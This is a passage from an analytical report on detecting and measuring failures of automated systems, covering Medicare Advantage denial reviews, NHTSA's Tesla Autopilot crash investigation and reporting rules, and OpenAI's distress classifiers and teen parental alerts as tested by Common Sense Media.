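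The pooled rate also hides large differences. UnitedHealth, the biggest insurer, received 42 per cent of the nursing-facility appeals and overturned its refusal in 99.7 per cent of them. A rate that high is good reason for the company to ask why it refused the care in the first place. For two more expensive kinds of care, patients appealed about a third of refusals, but insurers overturned a much smaller share of those appealed, 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation. An insurer that upholds most of its refusals on appeal may have been right or may be repeating its mistakes, and someone would have to read the files to find out which.

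AHIP, the insurers' association, objected that many refusals result from faulty paperwork and that care after a hospital stay is often wasteful. The Better Medicare Alliance, another industry group, said that insurers had dropped many authorisation requirements since 2024. The objection about paperwork is a reasonable argument against treating every overturned refusal as an error. But the inspectors had already addressed it in part in the 2022 sample, where they counted only requests that met the coverage rules and found cases in which the supposedly missing records were on file.

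### Which refusals involved software

The 13 per cent figure is not an error rate for AI, because the inspectors in the 2022 review did not record whether a program had recommended each prior authorisation denial. They traced those denials mainly to insurers' clinical criteria and demands for documents. They found that some payment denials occurred because insurers had programmed their claims systems wrongly or failed to update them. The inspectors had too few cases to estimate what share of denials each cause accounted for.

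One of these faults shows how a single sampled case can lead to a wider search. When a provider had several tax numbers, the system was supposed to send the claim to a person to choose the right one. Because of a programming mistake, it chose a number itself and made a physiotherapist in the insurer's network appear to be outside it, so the insurer refused to pay $108. The insurer found the fault only after the inspectors asked for the file, and then reported that the same mistake might have affected 163 other claims.

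The 2026 reviews are closer to current concerns about algorithms. Healthcare Dive reports that naviHealth, a claims processor owned by UnitedHealth, handled more than a third of requests for long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation, and denied them at higher rates than other contractors or insurers. A 2024 Senate report found that denial rates at UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS rose steeply after the companies began using algorithmic tools. UnitedHealth and Humana also face lawsuits over such tools. But a contractor's high denial rate doesn't show which of its decisions depended on an algorithm, or whether staff would have decided differently without one. The contractor may also receive different kinds of requests than others do.

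To answer that question, insurers would have to record, for each request, what the software recommended and whether a person changed it. Reviewers could then sample both kinds of refusal and compare the error rates. The need for such records is growing. In January 2026, the government began testing AI and other technology for prior authorisation in traditional Medicare in six states, according to KFF. This year the government is also piloting the collection of more detailed data from Medicare Advantage insurers, broken down by plan and type of service. These data would help locate high denial rates but would not by themselves separate software errors from human ones.

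### Who started the reviews

Outside pressure played a large part in all three cases. In Michigan, a television station reported on false accusations during 2015, claimants sued, and the Auditor General published critical findings. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, requested the inquiry that led to the first batch of reversals. After seeing the 93 per cent figure, he called for a review of all the remaining cases. The agency finished in August 2017, nearly four years after MiDAS had begun accusing people. In Australia, litigation forced the government to reopen the debts, and the Royal Commission reported only after most of the refunds had been paid.

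The Medicare inspectors had their own mandate and could demand files, so they did not need a lawsuit. Appeals had still given them a reason to look, because in 2018 they had reported that insurers overturned about 75 per cent of their own denials when someone appealed between 2014 and 2016. The sample took much longer than an appeal would have, and the inspectors published the results almost three years after the week they studied.

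Michigan could have used its appeals as a trigger in the same way. If staff had randomly sampled 50 computer-only findings that no one had appealed, they would probably have had to reverse about 42. That would have been enough to justify switching off automatic decisions while they investigated, even before they knew the exact error rate.

A sample that small would have helped few of the people accused. The full review led to $20.8 million in refunds, and shortly before it ended the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. A class action led to a $20 million settlement, but under a 2019 ruling described by the State of Michigan (2022), it could include only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. Approximately 3,000 people shared the settlement, according to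 Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, compared with the 49,910 whose cases the agency had reviewed.

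## Crash recorders and fleet data from automated vehicles

Modern cars record part of what happens in a crash, so investigators don't have to rely entirely on what drivers remember or choose to report. An event data recorder stores data from the seconds around a crash in the car itself, and someone has to retrieve it. Telemetry is data the car sends to its maker while in use. Both can reveal failures of driving software that no driver has complained about. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, used both in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024.

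### What the car keeps and what it sends

In the United States, a car's event data recorder saves data such as speed, braking, throttle position and seat-belt use when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The older federal standard covered the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. After petitions against the timetable, NHTSA (2026) allowed a four-year phase-in. A quarter of the vehicles a manufacturer builds from September 2028 must comply, and all of those it builds from September 2031, according to *USA*, a summary by the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

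Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a crash recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. Others normally need consent or a court order to read them, except in federal safety investigations. The US standard doesn't require a recorder to store whether driver-assistance software was on, so a readout may show that the car didn't brake but not whether a person or a program was controlling it.

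United Nations rules, which many other countries apply, do more to fill this gap, but mainly for highly automated cars. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which can steer and control speed together but requires the driver to watch the road at all times. At Levels 3 to 5, software does all the driving, at least in some conditions. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted Regulation No. 185 for these higher levels, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation requires cars to have a data storage system for automated driving, and manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road, as UN News (2026) reports. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane-keeping already required such a system to record each time the automation switched on or off or asked the driver to take over.

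The experts drafting the storage rules also agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Parts suppliers object to the amount of data. Their European association, CLEPA, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would needlessly raise costs. In May 2026, the experts were still discussing what the UN's ordinary event data recorders should store for Level 2 systems, which are already in millions of cars, according to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

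Telemetry lets carmakers learn of a crash without anyone going to the wreck. Tesla's cars send crash notifications and mileage over the mobile network, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The mileage supplies a denominator for calculating crash rates, which most incident databases lack. But the carmaker holds the data, and NHTSA has to request them. Most of the other Level 2 makers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customer claims to learn of crashes.

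### What NHTSA found in 956 Tesla crashes

NHTSA began its Autopilot inquiry in 2021 because of eleven crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes, and it later identified six more. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22002, which eventually covered about two million cars.

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 crashes up to August 2022, they studied video from the car's cameras, event data recorders and other logs. For 510 crashes over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, and had video and logs for only some of them. Their conclusions were as follows:

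| Conclusion | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| Full Self-Driving beta in use | 75 | 1 |
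| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The first three rows add up to the 467 crashes that NHTSA judged relevant in its closing document, the *ODI Resume* (2024). This total doesn't cover every crash that involved Tesla's driving software, because NHTSA listed crashes with the test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, separately and set aside 131 crashes for lack of information. If those 131 resembled the rest, about 74 of them would belong to the three relevant patterns.

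From the records, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 and at least ten in 19. An older event data recorder covers only the last five seconds and has no images, so it could not have shown this by itself. Investigators could also tell how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82 per cent of these, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

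NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Many of the drivers had passed the system's own attention checks. They might well not have known that the checks were too weak, and so had no reason to report a defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot to improve the system's warnings. NHTSA closed the investigation the following April and opened another to find out whether the change had worked.

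### Where the 467 crashes came from

Only 12 of the 467 crashes appear as consumer complaints to NHTSA. Tesla supplied 259, a separate system for reporting deaths and injuries supplied 10, and mandatory crash reports or the media supplied 421. These counts total 702 because many crashes came from more than one source. At least 213 crashes (259 + 421 − 467) are in both of the largest groups. Using that overlap to estimate how many crashes both groups missed, a method called capture-recapture, would be unreliable because Tesla provided much of the information for both.

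Complaints thus covered 2.6 per cent of the relevant crashes that NHTSA knew about. Their share of all such crashes may have been lower, since the total leaves out any crash that no source reported. But NHTSA verified that Autopilot was on in all 12 cases, and there may have been other genuine complaints it could not verify. Complaints covered 2 of the 13 fatal crashes, a larger share, but the numbers are too small to show that people report fatal crashes more reliably.

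Complaints were much more useful for a fault that seldom caused a crash. From November 2021, a growing number of Tesla owners told NHTSA that their cars braked suddenly for no reason. The agency opened an investigation in February 2022, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe*. Hard braking alone doesn't deploy an airbag, so a search limited to crash notifications would have missed most of these events. Tesla could have searched its driving logs for sudden braking on an empty road, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

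### Crashes that telemetry misses

Tesla receives crash data mostly when the car fires an explosive charge to deploy an airbag, tighten a seat belt or lift the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. NHTSA found from national statistics that airbags deployed in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in 2021. If airbags deployed equally often in Autopilot crashes, alerts based on airbags alone would miss about four in five of those reported to the police.

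The true share for Tesla could be higher or lower than 18 per cent. Seat-belt tighteners and bonnets also set off alerts, which helps Tesla detect more crashes, and Autopilot may be on during different kinds of journeys from those in the national figures. But the 18 per cent excludes crashes that nobody reported to the police, and telemetry probably misses most of those too.

Some of the most violent crashes can also go unrecorded, because the car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send its data, and a severe impact can destroy the antenna. NHTSA found that Tesla had not learned through telemetry of some crashes in which Autopilot was on. A company that studied only the alerts it received could therefore underestimate both how often its cars crash and how serious the crashes are.

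### The Standing General Order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it or during it, and one of the following happened:

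- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other person outside a car.

For Levels 3 to 5, companies must also report a crash within five days if any vehicle needed towing, and must report many less serious crashes by the middle of the following month. A late or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

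The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, as with the AI incident laws in Europe and California. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* defines notice broadly, to include telemetry, customer complaints, lawsuits and news stories, even if the company has not verified them. But it doesn't require a company to look for more details after it has reported. A company that hears of few crashes because its telemetry is poor can report few and still comply.

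NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimated that the agency would receive 3,704 Level 2 reports a year and about 5,400 for Levels 3 to 5. The Level 2 estimate is consistent with what companies have filed since the rules changed. It is also more than eight times the annual pace in NHTSA's first data release, which listed 392 crashes between June 2021 and mid-May 2022. Wider use and better detection could explain the rise, as they could for the counts of AI incidents. The 2025 amendment to NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) also changed which crashes companies have to report.

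### Why better detection can make a company look worse

Tesla reported 273 of the first 392 crashes, or 70 per cent. Honda reported 90 and Subaru 10, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most driver-assist crashes involved Teslas, new data show. But questions abound*. These counts can't be used to rank the companies by safety because they don't account for how many cars each company had on the road, how far people drove them with the system on, or how many crashes each company failed to detect.

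Differences in detection alone could reverse a safety ranking. Suppose drivers cover the same distance with two makers' systems. The first maker's cars have 1,000 serious crashes, and the company learns of 600 through telemetry. The second maker's cars have 2,000, but the company relies on customer claims and learns of only 200. The published data would make the first maker look three times as dangerous, although its cars have half as many serious crashes.

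NHTSA warns in its notes on the data that a maker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. If regulators or customers rank makers by these counts anyway, makers have a reason not to improve their telemetry.

Telemetry can't explain away NHTSA's findings about Autopilot, because the agency examined individual crashes and tested how different systems worked rather than relying on a comparison of crash counts. NHTSA also said that telemetry did not fully account for the difference in crash reports between Tesla and other makers. When a driver of a competing car adjusted the steering by hand, the system paused its steering and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the driver and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from helping to steer. This is good evidence of a weak design, but it doesn't show how many more crashes the design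 caused per mile.

### Thirty seconds or five

NHTSA counts a crash as involving automation if the system was on, or someone tried unsuccessfully to switch it on, at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Tesla uses a five-second window for the safety statistics it publishes on Full Self-Driving, according to a letter to NHTSA from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

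At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in five seconds and about 900 metres in 30. Suppose the system was on at impact in 100 crashes, had switched off within the last five seconds in 20 more, and had switched off between five and 30 seconds before impact in another 30. Counting every crash where the system was on within five seconds of impact gives 120, and extending the window to 30 seconds gives 150, or 25 per cent more. If the company uses the five-second window and counts the other 30 crashes as manual driving, the human drivers in its comparison will also look worse.

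EA22002 gives a little evidence on the size of the effect. In 55 of the crashes NHTSA studied in detail, the driver had apparently cancelled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash happened less than five seconds later. If a company treated the loss of steering as the end of automation, a five-second window would miss up to 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent. This is only one kind of crash, and the figure for Full Self-Driving could be quite different.

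A long window will include some crashes that had nothing to do with the software, such as when a driver calmly takes over and hits another car 25 seconds later, but a short one will miss cases in which the software created a dangerous situation or left the driver confused about who was in control. NHTSA decided in 2026 to keep the 30-second window, partly because of this confusion and partly because a change would make it harder to compare new reports with old ones. Including some irrelevant crashes is the smaller mistake for an early-warning system, since investigators can discard them later. Companies that publish crash rates could avoid much of the argument by giving separate counts for each interval.

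### Late reports and disputed statistics

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's reporting because many of the company's reports were about crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes preliminary signs of two technical causes. Communication faults in some cars may have kept Tesla from receiving crash data. Some data sources that were supposed to identify reportable crashes had also failed to do so, and Tesla had begun searching the older data for crashes it had missed. The sources listed in late reports included an "Internal Data Process Review", a data privacy request and something an employee had said.

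Tesla's search of its older data is a form of active surveillance, so counts for past months can still rise. NHTSA also asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry does not support. This matters because a company that trusted telemetry over its customers would fail to report the crashes that telemetry had missed.

The senators' letter of June 2026 followed a Reuters investigation into Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving is much safer than human driving, including one claim that it is ten times safer. According to the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed. The national figures include many milder crashes. If airbags deployed in half of the towed crashes, for example, this mismatch alone would make Teslas look twice as safe. The senators also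 object that Tesla compared its cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features.

The letter is a political document that relies heavily on Reuters and outside critics, and the senators did not analyse Tesla's data themselves. Their objections to the comparison are still sound if the senators describe Tesla's method correctly. Tesla also acknowledges in its own safety report that poor mobile reception and damage to the car can affect which events it captures, which supports the senators' point about telemetry.

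Their complaint about secrecy is partly overstated. They ask why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes, but the agency's order lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was built for, and the written account of the crash. The public can see the other fields, such as the month, the type of road and what the car hit. But without the written account, outsiders often can't tell what the software did.

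The senators asked NHTSA to collect mileage, the number of vehicles in use, and non-crash incidents, such as cars that block emergency vehicles. NHTSA had turned down similar requests in May. It called the order an early-warning mechanism not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could obtain mileage when it investigates a particular company. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's work. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give critics another chance to ask for more data.

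An NHTSA claim about Tesla shows how much crash rates depend on accurate mileage data. In January 2017, NHTSA announced that the rate of airbag crashes in Teslas had fallen by almost 40 per cent after the company installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Outside analysts sued to obtain the data and repeated the calculation. In *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, they concluded that the claim was not well founded because of problems with the figures for the cars' mileage when Autosteer was installed, which are needed to separate the miles driven before installation from those driven after.

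Even accurate mileage would not correct for makers' unequal ability to detect crashes. For that, NHTSA would need a list of crashes that doesn't depend on the makers. It already samples police crash reports to produce national estimates, including the 18 per cent figure for airbags. If event data recorders stored whether a Level 2 system was on, investigators could read the recorders from a random sample of those crashes and estimate how many involved each maker's system. Only a small share of crashes happen with automation on, so the sample would have to be large or focus on recent models with these systems.

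## OpenAI's classifiers for distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI uses classifiers to infer from what people type in ChatGPT whether they may be in danger. In October 2025 it published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It also uses automated flags to decide when to alert a teenager's parents. Errors can matter more in these alerts, because a missed one may leave a teenager without help, while the estimates can still be useful if some of the labels are wrong.

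### From written definitions to automated labels

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process. Staff map the possible kinds of harm, then measure them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside clinicians review the definitions. OpenAI then retrains the model or changes the product, and measures again.

OpenAI sets out the definitions in detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each guide describes the features of a sensitive conversation and of good and bad replies. The guide on emotional reliance, for instance, has to distinguish people who enjoy talking to ChatGPT from people who are becoming attached to it at the expense of their friends, health or obligations. The mental health guide covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs, such as an isolated delusion.

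Reviewers or software can use such a guide to label whether a user's message shows signs of distress, or whether the model's reply follows the guide. OpenAI published estimates based on both kinds of label.

### How many users show signs of distress

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. It handled about 18 billion messages a week, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental*. With those totals, OpenAI's percentages convert as follows:

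| Sign | Weekly users | People | Messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The share of users counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Dividing 9 million messages by 1.2 million users therefore doesn't give the number of such messages per person.

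Gizmodo added the three groups to get nearly three million people. But OpenAI notes that some users show more than one sign, so the true total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to just under 3 million. The figures also cover a single week, and OpenAI gave none for a longer period. Over a year, the number of people showing signs of psychosis or mania could range from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

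Some of these people were probably not in distress. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.03 per cent of users for psychosis or mania, 240,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The classifier will also have missed some real cases. OpenAI published neither the precision nor the recall of its classifiers, and did not say whether it had corrected the percentages for classifier errors. The figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially.

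They also can't show whether ChatGPT causes distress, because many people have such problems anyway. Platformer cites a survey in which 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had seriously thought about suicide during 2024. That is much higher than 0.15 per cent, but the survey figure covers a whole year and includes thoughts people may never have typed into a chatbot.

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months or a year, but OpenAI appears not to have released new percentages for users in distress. ChatGPT has grown to more than a billion weekly users by the company's count. There is no public evidence on whether the percentages have changed. If they have stayed the same, at least 700,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and at least 1.5 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning.

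### How often ChatGPT answers badly

None of the figures above is a count of failures, because a user in distress may get a good answer. Press accounts gave them alongside OpenAI's claim that bad answers had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent, and readers could easily mistake the two together for a measure of harm. The number of bad answers that remained depends on how common they were before the reduction. If ChatGPT had answered badly in 20 per cent of conversations about psychosis or mania, a 65 per cent reduction would leave 7 per cent, whereas a starting rate of 1 per cent would fall to 0.35 per cent. With 1.8 million such messages a week and one reply to each, there would be 126,000 bad answers a week in the first case and 6,300 in the second.

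OpenAI measured the improvement by estimating the change in live traffic, using software to grade replies in difficult test conversations, and asking clinicians to compare more than 1,800 replies. The test column below is calculated from the pass rates OpenAI published.

| Fall in bad answers | Live traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Difficult tests, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
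|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | about 90% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | about 60% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | about 95% | 42% |

All three methods showed an improvement, but of different sizes. The tests probably overstate it, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A model's replies vary between attempts, so even an unchanged model would pass some of the cases it had failed. The same caution applies to a newer figure in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which reports that OpenAI's models now follow its policies in about 99 per cent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model.

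Scores on difficult tests can also move in the opposite direction from results in live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes a comparison of new and old models on real users before launch. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test, 78.5 per cent against 81.2, but did better with real users. OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that live result. Most of its other live results had wide margins of error, and it reported only whether they had gone up or down.

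OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) comes closer to giving an absolute rate. It forecasts that 0.02 per cent of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, would break the company's rules on mental health, compared with 0.03 per cent for GPT-5.5. For the forecast, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. Software then labelled the new replies. At the 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, 0.02 per cent would be 3.6 million replies a week. However, GPT-5.6 Sol handles only part of ChatGPT's traffic, and OpenAI's other safeguards may block some bad replies before users see them.

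The method is good because it starts from ordinary conversations instead of hard cases. When OpenAI used it to reproduce GPT-5.5's own replies, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, with larger gaps for rarer problems. The company warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It also used a lenient statistical test, in which up to a tenth of unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance. The fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent may be real, but one such test is not strong evidence of it. OpenAI would need about 390,000 replies from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference in live traffic at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

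The sample also has gaps, because OpenAI excluded conversations with images or audio and used only those from people who let it use their data to improve its models. People who write about suicide may be more likely than others to refuse. An earlier OpenAI study of the method had the same restriction, although it covered about 1.3 million conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that public collections of chats can also give informative forecasts, so outsiders could try the method without OpenAI's private logs.

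Dividing the new rate by the old one does not show how often ChatGPT fails people in distress. In the newer estimate, 0.02 per cent of replies broke the mental health rules, while in the older one, 0.01 per cent of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, which would give an impossible failure rate of 200 per cent. The rules on replies also cover isolated delusions, and the two estimates come from different periods and classifiers. To calculate a failure rate, OpenAI would have to apply both labels to the same sample of conversations.

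### Disagreement and changing definitions

Clinicians who judged the same replies agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair. How good this is depends on the share of replies they found undesirable, which OpenAI did not publish. If it was half, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.4 to 0.5. If it was a fifth, chance agreement would be 68 per cent and kappa only about 0.1 to 0.3.

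Disagreement between clinicians affects any classifier that learns from their judgements or is checked against them. If two experts disagree about a quarter of replies, a classifier can't agree with both of them on those replies, so some of its apparent errors will reflect their disagreement. The agreement rate of 71 to 77 per cent applies only to judgements of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for how often clinicians agree that a user is in distress, and the estimates of 0.07 and 0.15 per cent depend on that judgement.

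OpenAI also warned in 2025 that it would keep revising its definitions and tools, so later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. This happened with the forecasts when the company changed its simulation method so much after GPT-5.5 that it could no longer fairly check its predictions for that model against what happened. It avoided the problem when comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol by running both through the new method. Similarly, it could measure changes in user distress by relabelling a stored sample of conversations from October 2025 with its current classifier, provided it was allowed to keep them.

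### When a flag reaches a parent

OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025. Software flags a possible danger, and specially trained staff read the exchange and may then notify the parents by email, text or push notification, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. OpenAI said at the time that it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that parents otherwise cannot see their child's conversations by default.

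The alerts are now part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says parents will be notified in "limited high-risk situations" and adds eating disorders to the subjects covered, which already included suicide and self-harm. The company's head of youth and families told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent is notified, and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour, as quoted in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

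This review can remove false alarms but can't recover cases the software missed, and staff may also dismiss some real dangers.

Many teenagers are outside the system. A parent gets alerts only if the teenager agrees to link their accounts, and the teenager can unlink them at any time. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, argues in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. A teenager who registers as an adult may also go undetected. Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school and saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never moved the accounts to the teen version.

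### Fourteen-year-olds who did not exist

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) reported that no parent account received an alert when testers posed as teenagers in danger. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account before starting to chat. They used four invented characters aged 13 to 17, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them contained explicit disclosures.

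The organisation did receive four alerts in separate, longer tests of ChatGPT's replies. Before the August launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one linked account. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of these warranted crisis resources, such as a helpline number. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which warranted crisis resources. This test also produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those subjects. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* mentions "only a handful of alerts" after conversations of up to an hour, which appears to combine the two tests.

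The system's four alerts for 792 serious prompts don't show that it caught 0.5 per cent of dangers, because one alert may cover a whole conversation, and a prompt that warrants a helpline number may not be serious enough to involve a parent.

OpenAI objected that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later updated its help pages to mention this. A spokesperson said most of the testing might have finished before the controls were active. The company attributed the delay to security and scale, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, and told Engadget that a technical issue may also have delayed messages. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and some for less, and stood by its interpretation.

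It did not say how many were in each group, and the result depends heavily on that number. If all 13 accounts were valid tests, no alerts would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system catches at most about 21 per cent of such conversations. If only five had been linked long enough, the upper limit would be 45 per cent. Both limits assume that the accounts were independent, but they shared four scripts and were all new. Publishing the linking time and the start and end of each conversation would settle much of the dispute. The delay would still be a weakness in the product, since a parent may link the accounts because they are worried that day.

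Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a disclosure is. The evidence for this is weak. The accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for longer and had sent far more prompts, which gave the system more chances to react. They were paid accounts, while those in the failed test were free. The organisation dates the test behind one of the suicide alerts to 28 August, three days after its post-launch testing began, so unless testers had used that account earlier, it had only a few days of history. A better test would send the same script from accounts that had all been linked for a week, some with no history, some with homework questions and some with earlier signs of distress.

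Common Sense Media, whose testing institute gets some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation, let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. Common Sense Media also sponsored a California law that will require parental alerts.

### What seeded tests can measure

Common Sense Media used a seeded test, in which testers put known cases into a system and count how many it catches. This measures recall directly, which is hard to do from ordinary logs. At a rate of 0.15 per cent, a reviewer would have to read the conversations of about 67,000 random users to find 100 with explicit signs of suicidal planning, but a tester can write 100 test cases. If the system caught 80 of them, its recall for cases like these would be 80 per cent, give or take 8 percentage points.

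The result applies only to cases like the ones the testers wrote. Real teenagers may hint at what they mean, joke about it or mention it once among questions about homework, so explicit scripts should be easier to detect and may overstate recall. But a human reviewer might dismiss a new account that discusses nothing but a crisis because it looks staged. Testers could reduce both problems by basing scripts on real conversations, with permission, and spreading them over accounts with ordinary histories.

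A missing alert also doesn't show which step failed. The classifier may have missed the conversation, an employee may have dismissed it, or the system may have failed to deliver the alert. Only OpenAI can find out, by looking up the test accounts in its own records. It could also run seeded tests regularly and publish the recall at each step, including how often its staff dismiss a conversation known to show danger.

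Common Sense Media also used known cases to test ChatGPT's replies. For 201 prompts that psychiatrists said warranted crisis resources, ChatGPT named a helpline, a professional or another medical resource in 77 per cent of replies before the August launch and 74 per cent after it, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The share naming a helpline fell more clearly, from 33 to 23 per cent, while the share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. The organisation acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen features may not have caused these changes.

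These results are compatible with OpenAI's forecast that 0.02 per cent of replies break its mental health rules. OpenAI's figure is a share of all replies, most of which have nothing to do with distress, while Common Sense Media's is a share of prompts chosen because they call for help. The standards also differ, because a reply can be harmless enough to satisfy OpenAI's rules without mentioning a helpline.

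Testers need harmless cases as well as seeded dangers to measure false alarms, because a system that alerted parents to every conversation would catch every danger. Common Sense Media included 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that its experts thought needed no crisis resource, and ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them. The test did not include a similar check on parental alerts, so it doesn't show how many parents would receive false alarms if OpenAI made its alerts more sensitive.

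## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Anthropic rated both the user's state and Claude's conduct in the same conversations, which OpenAI did not do. It used Clio, a tool that lets staff study conversations without reading them. It also compared the results with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which gives direct evidence of whether dissatisfied users would have alerted the company to these failures.

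### How Clio works

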